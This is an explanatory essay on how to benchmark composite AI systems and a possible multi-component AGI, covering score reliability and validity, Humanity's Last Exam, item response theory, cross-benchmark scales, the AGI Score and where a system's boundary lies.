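# Benchmarking AGI systems built from many components: what language-model evaluation offers and where it falls short

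## What a composite AI system is, and why general AI might be one

A composite AI system combines one or more trained models with other interacting components, such as search engines, databases, code interpreters and checking routines. Examples include a chatbot that searches the web before it answers and a coding assistant that runs the programs it writes. Some researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to take this form too. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) define AGI as a general-purpose system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform, and they think it may first appear as a network of AI systems rather than as one very capable model. Developers compare AI systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The best-established benchmarks were developed for single language models, and there is no agreed benchmark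 yet for a composite AGI.

### One system and its parts

Suppose a company builds a research assistant, and a user asks it whether battery packs or solar panels have fallen in price faster since 2010. A planner splits the question into steps: find both price series, calculate how fast each price fell per year, and write the answer. A retriever searches a document collection and returns the passages that best match each step. A language model, a network trained on a very large body of text to produce more text, reads the passages and drafts the answer. It also writes a short program to do the arithmetic, and a code tool runs it. A memory stores information for later use, such as the user's preference for inflation-adjusted prices. A checker compares every figure in the draft with the retrieved passages and sends the draft back if one does not match.

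A *model*, in the strict sense, is one trained network without the software around it. The planner, the drafting step and the checker may each use a different model, or the same model with different instructions. A *component* is any part that a developer could take out and replace, so the assistant has six. The *scaffold* (many developers say "harness") is the software that joins the components, passes text between them and stops the loop after, say, ten rounds. A model in a scaffold that takes actions over several steps towards a goal is an *agent*, and several agents that share a task make an *agent team*. Some teams have a main agent that starts *subagents*. As the programmer Willison describes it, a subagent begins with a fresh context (the text that a model can take into account at one time), solves a single problem and returns the answer to the agent that started it.

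Writers use "agent" in different senses, which causes confusion. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, Lynch (2026) uses it only for the software that connects a model to files and commands, such as Claude Code or Codex. This is roughly the scaffold, without the model. Readers need to know this to understand Lynch's complaint that agents have stagnated while models have improved.

A *configuration* is one choice for each component. If the company has three candidates for each of its six components, it can build 3⁶ = 729 different research assistants, not counting changes to the instructions or the limit on rounds.

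Most of the literature says "compound AI system" where this account says "composite". Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, an essay from the blog of Berkeley's AI research laboratory, gave the term its currency. They count as compound any system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components, and they include repeated calls to a model among the components. On that definition one model becomes a composite system as soon as a program calls it several times and combines the answers. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, draw the boundary from the other side: further training of a model does not make it compound, because it refines the model and joins it to nothing. They write the general form as

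Compound AI system = f(L, C, D)

where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components, each with its own function, output and parameters, and D the design, meaning which part passes its output to which, and under what rules. For the research assistant, L holds between one and three models, C holds the retriever, the code tool and the memory, and D is the loop of planning, searching, drafting and checking. The notation works well as an inventory. It offers no way to calculate how good the system will be from the quality of L and C, and much of the difficulty of testing composite systems comes from there.

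### Testing the research assistant

To test its assistant, the company writes 200 research questions, each with a reference answer and a rule for judging replies. Each question is a *task*, and the whole set with its scoring rule is a *benchmark*. One attempt by one configuration at one task is a *run*. Every run leaves a *trace*, a record of messages, tool calls and intermediate results, including the steps the planner proposed, the passages retrieved and what the checker rejected. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls a run a "trial" and a trace a "transcript", and it runs several trials per task because a model's output varies between attempts. The *score* is a number calculated from the runs. If the assistant gets 140 of the 200 questions right, it scores 70%.

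*Reliability* is the extent to which that number, or the ranking it leads to, would stay the same if the company repeated the test under other acceptable conditions. It is a property of the measurement, so a dependable assistant can have an unreliable score. One source of unreliability is sampling. If the 200 questions are a random draw from a larger pool, and the assistant would answer 70% of the pool correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, so a rival that scores 72% may be no better. Other acceptable conditions could include a second attempt at the same questions, a different but equally competent grader, or a search index from the following week.

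*Validity* is how well a score supports the claim drawn from it. A score of 70% on questions with short numerical answers supports a claim about similar questions much better than it supports the claim "this system can do research", however many times the test is repeated. Poor validity can also make a system look worse than it is. Anthropic describes an agent that failed a test as written although it had found a better solution for the user than the one the test's designers had in mind.

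### Reasons to expect a composite AGI

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a Future of Humanity Institute report, proposes viewing advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a mind. Software engineers already build complex services by combining specialised providers, some of which only coordinate others. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each AI service as a tile covering part of it. The system sends each request to the nearest tile. If a task falls into a gap between tiles, a service that develops other services can train a new one to fill it.

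The argument then relies on a definition of general intelligence, which requires the capacity to learn and apply an indefinitely broad range of knowledge and capabilities. A set of services that can extend itself can develop and apply an indefinitely broad range of services, which provide knowledge and capabilities. If the services are integrated well enough, the set is therefore already a general intelligence, and it need not be a single agent.

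This shows that a composite could count as general, but not that anyone will build general AI that way. Since 2019, single language models have come to translate, write code and summarise contracts, contrary to the impression some readers took from the report that every task in the economy would get its own model, trained from scratch. Drexler's scheme allows for this because its tiles can be any size, but "composite" is a less informative description of a system with one enormous tile and a few small ones. His inclusion of a service that creates other services has held up better, but it makes testing harder, because a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks measures the services a system already has and misses its ability to create more.

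Zaharia and colleagues were writing about products, and their reasons are more practical. Improving quality through better engineering often costs less than more training. They imagine a model that solves 30% of programming-contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise that to 35%, while a system that samples many programs from the same model and tests each one might reach 80%. (These numbers are hypothetical, but Google's contest system AlphaCode 2 did work this way, with up to a million candidate programs per problem.) A model's training data also contains nothing about later events, so the model needs a retriever for recent information, and it needs outside software to ensure that users get answers only from files they have permission to read. Filters and fact-checkers give developers control that training cannot guarantee. A single model also has a fixed price and level of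 quality, but applications differ in what they need. A code-completion tool must be cheap, while a legal opinion may be worth several dollars. According to the essay, 60% of the applications built on language models at the data company Databricks used retrieval, and 30% chained several steps.

Another reason general AI might be composite is that different designs have different strengths. The Transformer, the network design behind most language models, is strong at working with what is currently in its context, while the selective state-space model is better at long-term memorisation, and networks that mix the two have done better than pure ones. Extending this reasoning gives a general system made of perhaps five kinds of network block, a few dozen classical algorithms for search and planning, and a dozen or so tools such as a physics simulator and a theorem prover. Only the algorithms and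 tools outside the network make such a system composite, because different blocks inside one trained network still form one model and can be tested as one. The argument for adding these outside components is efficiency, since a dedicated solver can handle some kinds of problem with a tiny fraction of the computation that a neural network needs.

In such a system, one model still does most of the thinking. *Language model cognitive architecture*, a wiki entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, calls this model the "cognitive engine", with memory and other components to fill its gaps, and describes such systems as a likely candidate for the first AGI that acts on its own. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a system without a central model. Under their *patchwork AGI* hypothesis, general ability first appears in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. Their example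 is a financial analysis that no single agent in the group can produce. Agent A takes the request and delegates the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trend, and agent A writes up the result.

Tomašev and colleagues give economic grounds for expecting such groups of agents to spread. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and a market develops for specialists and for software that routes work among them. Common standards make agents easier to connect. The Model Context Protocol links them to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol links them to each other. If connecting agents stays difficult, the network stays sparse and general ability arrives later or not at all. If it becomes very easy, general ability could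 emerge abruptly, perhaps when someone introduces a better orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work. The group could even include humans, provided they do narrow jobs and the agents set the objectives.

The financial example only weakly supports the hypothesis, because no agent can write the report alone when each has only one kind of tool. If agent A had the search engine, the document parser and the code interpreter, it might be able to write the report itself. Stronger support would come from cases where dividing the labour achieves something that a well-equipped single agent could not achieve at the same cost. Tomašev and colleagues also point to limits of individual agents, such as most models' inability at the time to complete software tasks that take a person three hours. That figure quickly became outdated, and by late 2026 models often finish tasks that would take a skilled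 person a day or more.

### Stronger models absorb the work of other parts

In October 2026 Anthropic advised business customers to build fewer subagents. Its *Building agents* (2026) describes a design that the company's engineers repeatedly see: a classifier that guesses what the user wants, a fixed chain of reasoning steps, separate branches for different kinds of customer, and an orchestrator on top. The engineers found that the model no longer needed most of this structure. One clear set of instructions, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would cover most uses. In comparisons across several companies, a single agent with "skills" (packages of instructions that it loads when a task needs them) frequently beat the subagent design on quality, and often cost less and answered faster.

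The Japanese edition, Anthropic's *エージェントの構築* (2026), gives reasons for using a single agent instead of an orchestrator with subagents. A single agent has the result of every earlier step and can connect them, whereas an orchestrator receives only the summaries its subagents send back, and details get lost at each handover. Loading skills and tool descriptions on demand keeps the context from filling up, which used to be a main reason for dividing the work. Models have also improved, markedly since Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic has cut the standing instructions of Claude Code, its coding agent, by more than 80% for its more capable models. One customer that compared the two designs found the single agent about twice as fast.

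Others report the same drift. Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of Vercel, which makes a tool that builds web applications from descriptions, told a conference that smarter models had let its developers simplify the scaffold (InfoQ, 2026). He said the models now write intermediate code where the company used to rely on predefined subagents. Mollick (2026), who teaches management, had predicted that people would have to design the organisation of agent teams much as they design companies. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, he retracts that prediction and says models can learn to organise the work themselves. In another guide, *Agent Harness Design*, Anthropic says that a scaffold encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do on its own, and that developers should retest those assumptions as models improve.

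This evidence has limits. Anthropic sells models and is reporting on its own customers, and some of the designs it replaced were poor examples of a team because they had copied the company's organisation chart, with one subagent for each department. Anthropic still recommends subagents where an overfull context measurably hurts performance, where tasks can run in parallel, or where one agent struggles to choose among its tools. Its own engineers used three agents (a planner, a generator and an evaluator) to build complete applications in coding sessions of several hours, and Anthropic says the scaffold's design substantially affects long coding work. Lynch watched a coding tool divide a feature into ten subtasks that could have run in parallel and then carry them out one after another. The scaffold was the bottleneck in that case, so a better model might not have helped.

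The simplified agent is still a composite system, with a model, data tools, skills and output checks. Stronger models have mainly absorbed planning, routing and the division of labour among copies of similar models. They have not removed the reasons for composition that have little to do with intelligence: fresh information, permissions, independent checking, price, and the fact that different people own different data and services. So the case against composites applies strongly to elaborate teams but only weakly to composition in general. A future general system could plausibly be one dominant model with a thin layer of tools, or a large population of agents, and there is not yet enough evidence to tell which. For Mollick's agents, the answer may even change from run to run, because the model determines how many helpers to start.

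### Pipelines, teams and open groups

The word "composite" therefore covers systems that need quite different tests, and who controls the structure makes the largest difference.

In a *fixed pipeline*, ordinary code determines the order of steps. The research assistant would be one if every question went through planning, retrieval, drafting and checking in that order. Testers can record what enters and leaves each step, replace one component while keeping the others fixed, and see where an error first appeared. Components can still interact in unexpected ways, since a language model may write search queries that suit one retriever and not another. But runs are easy to compare because they all follow the same steps in the same order.

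A *team assembled by one developer* lacks that regularity. If the research assistant's planner becomes an agent that can start three searchers for one question and none for the next, two runs on the same task may share few steps. The developer still owns every part, can read every trace and can repeat the test with one part replaced. Testers need more runs per task and a *matched baseline*, which is a simpler system, such as one agent, given the same tasks, tools and budget. Without it, the team's high score might come only from extra computation.

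An *open group* consists of agents with different owners that find each other through shared protocols or markets. The research assistant joins one when it buys a market forecast from another firm's agent, whose model and instructions it cannot inspect. Nobody has the full configuration, and because membership may change between runs, nobody can repeat a test exactly. Tomašev and colleagues concentrate on this case because a developer who builds a modular AGI on purpose can at least test it and add safeguards during development, whereas a patchwork that emerges unplanned may go unnoticed because it has no clear moment of arrival.

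They propose to recognise one by whether the group routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a broad enough range of cognitive domains. In practice, observers would track the hardest tasks that the best coalitions of agents complete, the rate at which new collaborations produce new abilities, and the formation of stable, densely connected clusters in the network. This is closer to monitoring an economy than to setting an exam. It is also demanding, because showing that no member can solve a task alone requires testing the members individually, with adequate tools and budgets. Finding the best coalition requires searching among a great many, since even twenty agents can form more than a million different groups.

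### What a score describes

Even a simple composite makes a score hard to interpret. When Google launched its Gemini model, it reported a score of 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Zaharia and colleagues point out that this figure came from a program that drew 32 reasoned answers from the model for each question, returned the most common one if enough of them agreed, and otherwise used an answer given without written reasoning. The same model scored 83.7% with ordinary prompting, which put five worked examples before the question, so the difference of about six points came from the procedure around the model.

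Conversely, a fault in the scaffold can be mistaken for an improvement in the model. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case from Buleandra, an Anthropic engineer, in which a newer model scored well above its predecessor on a test that involved database queries. The newer model tended to limit how many rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test's scaffold. Once Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. A falling score is just as hard to interpret, because the total doesn't distinguish between possible causes. In the examples that Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives for coding agents, the model could have been overconfident about an ambiguous request, skipped the final tests or invented a command option.

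A score's *object of measurement* is the thing it is meant to describe, and a system of many parts has several candidates. For the research assistant's 70%, they include the language model, the retriever, the scaffold, this one configuration out of 729, and the whole family of assistants the company might build from the same parts. Each would support a different decision, such as which model to buy, which component to repair or whether to release the product.

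## What language-model benchmarking offers, and the assumptions it makes

A benchmark for a single language model mostly avoids this ambiguity. The developer supplies one trained network, the tester supplies the questions and instructions and marks the answers, and the score describes the network. Much of this procedure can also be used for composite systems, but parts of it depend on conditions that those systems don't meet. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, illustrates both points. In early 2025 the best model on the full set scored 8%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, though under conditions that make the two scores hard to compare.

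### Making an exam for models

The makers of a benchmark first choose an ability to test. HLE tests expert academic knowledge and reasoning, using questions with one short, checkable answer. Older exams of this kind had become too easy. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper in *Nature*, reports that models now get more than 90% on MMLU, the exam in the Gemini example. The choice of ability limits what can be concluded from a score. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, says that models which do well on GPQA Diamond, an earlier set of graduate-level science questions, can answer other questions of the same sort. That does not show whether they can do science, and the same limit applies to HLE.

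Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* from subject experts and rejected any that several leading models could answer. Expert reviewers then checked the remaining questions in two rounds. Rejecting questions that current models can answer makes low early scores almost inevitable, so the 8.0% scored by OpenAI's o1, the best of these models on the full set, does not mean that it had 8% of an expert's knowledge.

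The difficulty filter also favors questions with wrong reference answers, because models that answer them correctly are marked wrong. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that in July 2025 FutureHouse, a research laboratory, suggested that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and that HLE's own team partly replicated the finding. If 30% of an answer key is wrong, someone who answers every question correctly scores about 70%. HLE's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

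A model can score well because it saw the answers in training. Phan and colleagues published most of their questions but kept a further set private, so a large gap between a model's public and private scores would suggest memorisation. A model with search access can also find answers online. Scale AI describes using search-connected models to flag questions whose answers might be on the web. Auditors then checked the flagged questions by hand, removed those with answers that were easy to find, and replaced some of them from a backup pool. Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, goes further by using 657 private tasks in its version of AutomationBench, a test of office work across simulated business programs.

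The instructions must be the same for every model. HLE uses a standard prompt that requires an explanation of the model's reasoning, a final answer and a confidence estimate. Artificial Analysis gives plain instructions without worked examples. The company refers to "identical conditions", but it allows adjustments that it considers fair. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for models that reason at length before answering, unless the developer recommends another value. It also allows each reasoning model as much output as its developer says it can produce.

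HLE used another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to decide whether an answer matches the reference, so that "0.5" and "one half" count as the same. Scores therefore depend partly on the grading model. The effect can be small. When Artificial Analysis changed its grading models in August 2026, most scores on its index moved by less than a point, and the largest change was a rise of 2.7. Longer tasks need other methods. In AutomationBench, a program inspects the final state of the simulated business software, and a run that breaks a guardrail gets zero, however much of the job it finished. HLE also measures calibration, using the confidence that models state. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The early models were poorly calibrated and often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

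### From answers to a score

The usual score is the share of first attempts that succeed, averaged over repeated runs where there are any. Its uncertainty has two sources, the choice of tasks and the variation between runs, and repeats help with only one of them. With *n* tasks and *k* runs of each,

SE² = (V_task + V_run / k) / n

where SE is the standard error, V_task is the variance between tasks in the chance of success, and V_run is the average variance between runs on the same task. Take Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that an agent does through a computer's command line, which Artificial Analysis runs three times each. Suppose a model scores 50%. If it solves half the tasks every time and the others never, V_task is 0.25, V_run is zero, and the standard error is 6.2 percentage points no matter how many repeats the tester pays for. If it has an even chance on every task, V_task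 is zero, and three runs bring the error down from 6.2 points to 3.6. (Where many models have run in many scaffolds, leaderboard data allow a finer division of the variance.)

Comparisons can be more precise than single scores because both models answer the same questions. Suppose model A answers 530 of 1,000 questions correctly and model B answers 500. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the three-point difference is 2.2 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But suppose the models are both right or both wrong on 910 questions, and on the other 90, A alone is right 60 times and B alone 30 times. Only those 90 questions contribute to the difference in scores. Its standard error is then √(90 − 30²/1000) / 1000, or 0.9 points, and A's lead is more than three times as large as its error. The same method applies to composite systems,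 for example when a tester compares two retrievers in an otherwise unchanged assistant.

Many testers then combine benchmarks into an index. Artificial Analysis gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each. HLE-Diamond counts for 10%, so a model that gains ten points on it gains one point on the index. Another component, AA-Briefcase, tests models on long office projects and produces an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons of their work. To combine this rating with percentages, the company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so Fable 5.2's rating of 1785 becomes 0.64. The conversion is reasonable, but another equally reasonable divisor would change the gaps between models.

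A test becomes saturated, and stops distinguishing between models, once the best of them get nearly everything right. Burnham dates GPQA to the end of 2023 and its saturation to the winter of 2025, which is a long time for a test to last by current standards. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September 2026 because it was saturated. An earlier version of the index gave the original HLE a weight of 10%, and HLE-Diamond has since replaced it.

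Replacement benchmarks become more expensive as the tasks get harder. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski has tried to address this with MirrorCode, a benchmark whose difficulty he can increase. An AI system has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but cannot read. The programs range from tiny utilities to roughly 100,000 lines of code. But AI systems could do many of the tasks before the benchmark was released. Burnham still sees value in such a benchmark, because even a test that is saturated on the day of release replaces a vague impression of what AI can do with a definite finding.

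### "With tools" already means a system

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the 74.2% on HLE as a result "with tools". *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows what this can involve. It lists web search, a tool that fetches web pages, code execution, and software that compressed the context every 50,000 tokens (word fragments), up to 3 million in total. The set-up blocked sources known to discuss HLE. Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript for signs that the system had looked up an answer, and confirmed cases counted as wrong. The exam therefore tested a composite system made up of a model, several tools, and a scaffold with its own way of managing the context.

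Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, a difference of about eight points. Most of the rise from 8% to 74.2% therefore probably comes from better models. Tools may add a different amount to Fable 5.2's score, because it may search more skilfully or depend less on search, so subtracting eight points from that score would not reliably isolate the model's contribution.

Even a score listed under one model's name may come from more than one model. Anthropic ran these tests with Fable's safeguards on, and the safeguards redirect many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, so an Opus model may have answered some of HLE's biology questions. On Artificial Analysis's HLE page, one top entry, at 55.5%, is listed as Claude Fable 5 with the label "Opus 4.8 Fallback", so readers can at least see that the score is for both models together.

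Public comparisons often omit such details. Zoom created its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* partly because the official leaderboard focuses on models without tools. Zoom also criticizes other lists for mixing scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions. Among the early results, for example, o3-mini's 13.4% isn't directly comparable with o1's 8.0%, because o3-mini was tested only on the text questions.

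### A grid of scenarios and metrics

Several older methods carry over to multi-component systems better than a single exam score does. One comes from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), in which Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford objected that developers tested their models on different tasks and reported little besides accuracy. HELM uses a grid whose rows are scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news articles, and whose columns are seven metrics: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. With 16 core scenarios, the grid has 112 cells, of which HELM filled 98. It ran 30 models under the same conditions. The average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios before HELM, and on 96% afterwards.

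The models are long out of date, but the grid is still useful because the best system often depends on the column. In Anthropic's own table, Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 on AA-Briefcase by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders check the work against a list of requirements. On the Elo rating, which also reflects the quality of the analysis and presentation, Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead, 1800 to 1785. A composite system needs further columns for money, time and harmful side effects, since a developer can often raise accuracy by spending more money or time, or by allowing more side effects. Readers can also see in a grid which results are missing, which they can't see in an average.

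### Item response theory

A plain percentage treats every question alike. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates weaker from stronger test-takers. When θ equals *b*, the chance is one half. Take a model with θ = 1 and two questions with *a* = 1. On an easy question with *b* = −1, its chance of success is 88%. On a hard one with *b* = 2, it is 27%. If the hard question had *a* = 3, the chance would be only 5%, while a model with θ = 3 would get it right 95% of the time. A question like that is worth a great deal to a tester who wants to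 tell these two models apart. One with *a* near zero tells the tester almost nothing, and a negative *a*, where better models do worse, often means that the reference answer is wrong.

Testers of composite systems could use item response theory to pick a short set of informative tasks, which matters when one run is expensive. They should be careful with the single ability score θ, though, because adding a component can change which tasks are harder. Suppose a factual question has difficulty *b* = 2 and a proof has *b* = 1, both estimated from models without tools. If the models are then given a search engine, the factual question becomes trivial while the proof stays as hard as before. The proof is now the harder task, and no increase in θ can reproduce that reversal. In human testing, this problem is called differential item functioning, which means that a question is harder for one group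 than for another group of equal ability. It is likely to be common among composite systems because a component often helps with only one sort of task.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Benchmarks go out of use so quickly that an old model and a new one may have no test in common. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues apply much the same formula to whole benchmarks. They model the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

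score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the S-shaped function from the previous formula, C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b how steeply scores on it rise with capability. Models that have taken two benchmarks connect them. Let both slopes be 1 and set the difficulty of an old benchmark at 0. If a connecting model scores 88% on the old benchmark and 50% on a new one, its capability is 2, and so is the new benchmark's difficulty. A model that scores 60% on the old test then has a capability of 0.4, and one that scores 60% on the new test has 2.4, though the two never met on the same questions.

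The method requires the connecting model to have the same setup on both benchmarks. If the model is tested alone on the old benchmark but with search and code tools on the new one, the tools' benefit makes the new benchmark appear easier than it is in the fit, and every other system tested on it looks weaker than it is.

Some critics reject measuring distances on such scales, because benchmark scores have no natural unit. The designer of a benchmark decides how many tasks of each difficulty to include, and so determines where scores will rise steeply. If 40 of 100 tasks depend on the same skill, a model that acquires it gains 40 points, which looks like a burst of progress on a chart, whereas with only four such tasks the chart would show no visible jump. On this view, scores can roughly rank systems and record milestones, but cannot show that progress has doubled or that a system is halfway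 to general intelligence. Adding more benchmarks may not help, because their designers tend to favor similar tasks, so twenty benchmarks provide much less evidence than twenty independent ones would.

There are good replies to this difficulty, though they do not remove it. Some measures have a natural unit, such as the length of the tasks a system can complete, in hours of human work, or the money it earns. A joined scale can also be related to an outside unit, as when Ho and colleagues use theirs to estimate that training a model of a given capability takes about six times less computation each year. Adamczewski gives the more practical reply that people who complain about a benchmark's flaws should consider how they would feel with no benchmark at all.

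For composite systems, this dispute affects whether components appear to *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on which others are present. Suppose a retriever raises a weak model's score from 50% to 73% and a strong model's from 88% to 95%. In percentage points, it helps the weak model about three times as much, which suggests an interaction. In the units of the formula above, it adds 1 to both scores, so there is no interaction. Choosing between two finished systems requires only knowing which scores higher, but claims about how components combine also require a defensible unit.

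### The AGI Score

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. They pick ten broad abilities, give each 10% of the total score, and describe tasks that test them. An AI that can do all the tasks has an AGI Score of 100%.

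| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These models date from 2023 and 2025, and the project's website still gave no later scores in August 2026, so 57% is not an estimate of current AI capability. Unlike a benchmark such as HLE, the framework only specifies tasks and leaves the marking to whoever runs the test, using the best materials available at the time. That protects it from saturation and memorised answers, but two careful testers may arrive at different totals.

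Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total. A system could score 90% with a zero for long-term memory storage, and the resulting amnesia would severely limit it in most work. An equally weighted average is also only one way to combine the ten scores. A geometric mean would give both models zero, because it multiplies the scores and each model has at least one zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the whole profile of scores, which is the most useful part of their proposal for anyone testing a composite system.

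However, the profile divides intelligence by ability, while a developer builds a system from components, and the two do not match one to one. In the research assistant, the retriever affects general knowledge, the avoidance of invented facts, and memory for earlier conversations. Remembering what a user said last week takes a store, a retriever that finds the right entry, and a model that uses the entry when it is relevant. The company can tell from a low score for memory storage that something is missing, but not which part to replace.

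### Whether search and memory should count

Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of components that stand in for an ability, calling them "capability contortions" that create a brittle illusion of generality. One is the use of a very long context in place of long-term memory, such as loading in an entire codebase. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks. The other is external search, which compensates for the model's inability to recall reliably what it learned in training. Search also hides a more serious gap, the lack of a memory that the system updates from its own private experience.

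Search should not count towards a claim about the model alone, but it should count towards a claim about the whole system. The same distinction applies when testing people. An examiner who wants to know what a candidate remembers takes away their phone, while an employer who wants to know whether someone can do the job lets them keep it. A composite system is more like the employee, so testing it without search would measure something that nobody intends to use.

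The authors' tasks are closer to the second view than their discussion suggests. To test memory storage, they propose asking what was on a user's grocery list, or telling the system to format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week. A system that keeps notes and consults them at the right moment could pass. They also suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's weights, but a developer could presumably remove and replace that module too. And they tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which OpenAI's software chooses between a faster model and a slower one that reasons for longer. Their objection is therefore better understood as a prediction that search and long contexts will fail on tasks that involve weeks of accumulated experience, or lessons the system must apply without a reminder. It cannot be an objection to added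 parts as such. Testers can check the prediction by including such tasks and recording what each answer costs. If a composite passes, it is hard to see what further ability it lacks, though the model inside it may still lack one.

### What composite systems change

All these methods share some assumptions that hold well enough for a single model. The first to fail for a system of many components is that the system stays the same throughout testing. AA-Briefcase simulates office projects that last several weeks, with two to five tasks a week, and an assistant with a working memory would change between the first week and the last. Artificial Analysis prevents this by running each task separately, so the model cannot see its earlier work, and by supplying standard files for later weeks. This makes the scores comparable but gives a system no credit for learning on the job. Without these precautions,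 the order of the tasks would affect the scores, and the standard error formula, which treats tasks as independent, would no longer apply.

Exam scores are also more informative when each answer costs roughly the same. Mythos Preview had up to 3 million tokens for a question on HLE, while Artificial Analysis normally limits models that do not reason at length to 16,384 output tokens. The first limit is about 180 times the second, though they do not count quite the same thing. At Fable 5.2's list prices, 3 million tokens cost $24 if all are fresh input and $120 if all are output. A system that can start helpers on its own could spend a hundred times as much on one question as on the next, and an average score would not show the difference.

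A test that uses a live internet connection cannot be repeated under the same conditions. Anyone who repeats an HLE run with web search a year later will be searching a different web, with new pages that discuss the questions. Testers can block these pages, as Anthropic did, but only after they find them. Artificial Analysis cuts off internet access for AA-Briefcase, which makes the test repeatable but excludes any system whose strength is finding current information.

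Testers also rely on a known developer more than they may realise. Artificial Analysis gets each reasoning model's output limit from its developer and, where it can, gets token counts from the company that serves the model. When the research assistant buys a market forecast from another firm's agent, there may be nobody to provide this information or say whether the agent still uses the same model as the day before.

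### Where the system ends

A single language model has a clear boundary because it is one file of numbers that takes in text and produces text. The boundary of a composite system is partly a choice, and that choice affects the score. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe evaluation as establishing whether a system and its agents are fit for purpose, both at deployment and throughout operation. This requires knowing what belongs to the system, and Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can get this wrong. A company may believe that it controls every agent in its customer service, and so design its tests with human customers in mind. Then a customer sends their own AI agent to negotiate a refund. That agent is now part of the system, but the company neither controls it nor knows how it works.

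The company could draw the boundary around its own agent and treat the customer's agent as part of the test conditions. Its score would then be repeatable, but it would depend on which customer agents the testers chose, and the agents customers use will change. Or the company could include both agents within the boundary. The score would then describe what happens in a negotiation, but the company cannot obtain the system's full configuration. Ownership does not determine the boundary either. When a company runs its agent on a supplier's model, Reid and colleagues count the two firms as jointly deploying one agent, although they own different parts of it.

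A narrow boundary also misses behaviour that arises only when several agents interact over many rounds and adapt to each other's output. Reid and colleagues call this the "single-agent evaluation gap". A company could test its service agent and the customer's agent separately, find nothing wrong with either, and still not know how a conversation between them would go.

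## What the scores of parts can and cannot say about the whole

Testing parts separately is attractive because there are far fewer parts than possible systems. The company with three candidates for each of its six components has 18 parts to test, but 729 possible research assistants. How well the 18 scores predict the performance of the 729 assistants depends on how the parts are connected, whether they fail on the same tasks, and whether the effect of one part depends on another.

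### Chains of steps

The easiest structure to analyse is a chain, in which every step must succeed for the system to succeed. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that all *n* succeed is the product of their individual chances:

P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A chain of four steps that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds 81% of the time (0.95⁴). With 20 such steps, the chain succeeds 36% of the time. For a 20-step chain to succeed 90% of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.5% of the time, so small differences between good components matter a great deal in long chains.

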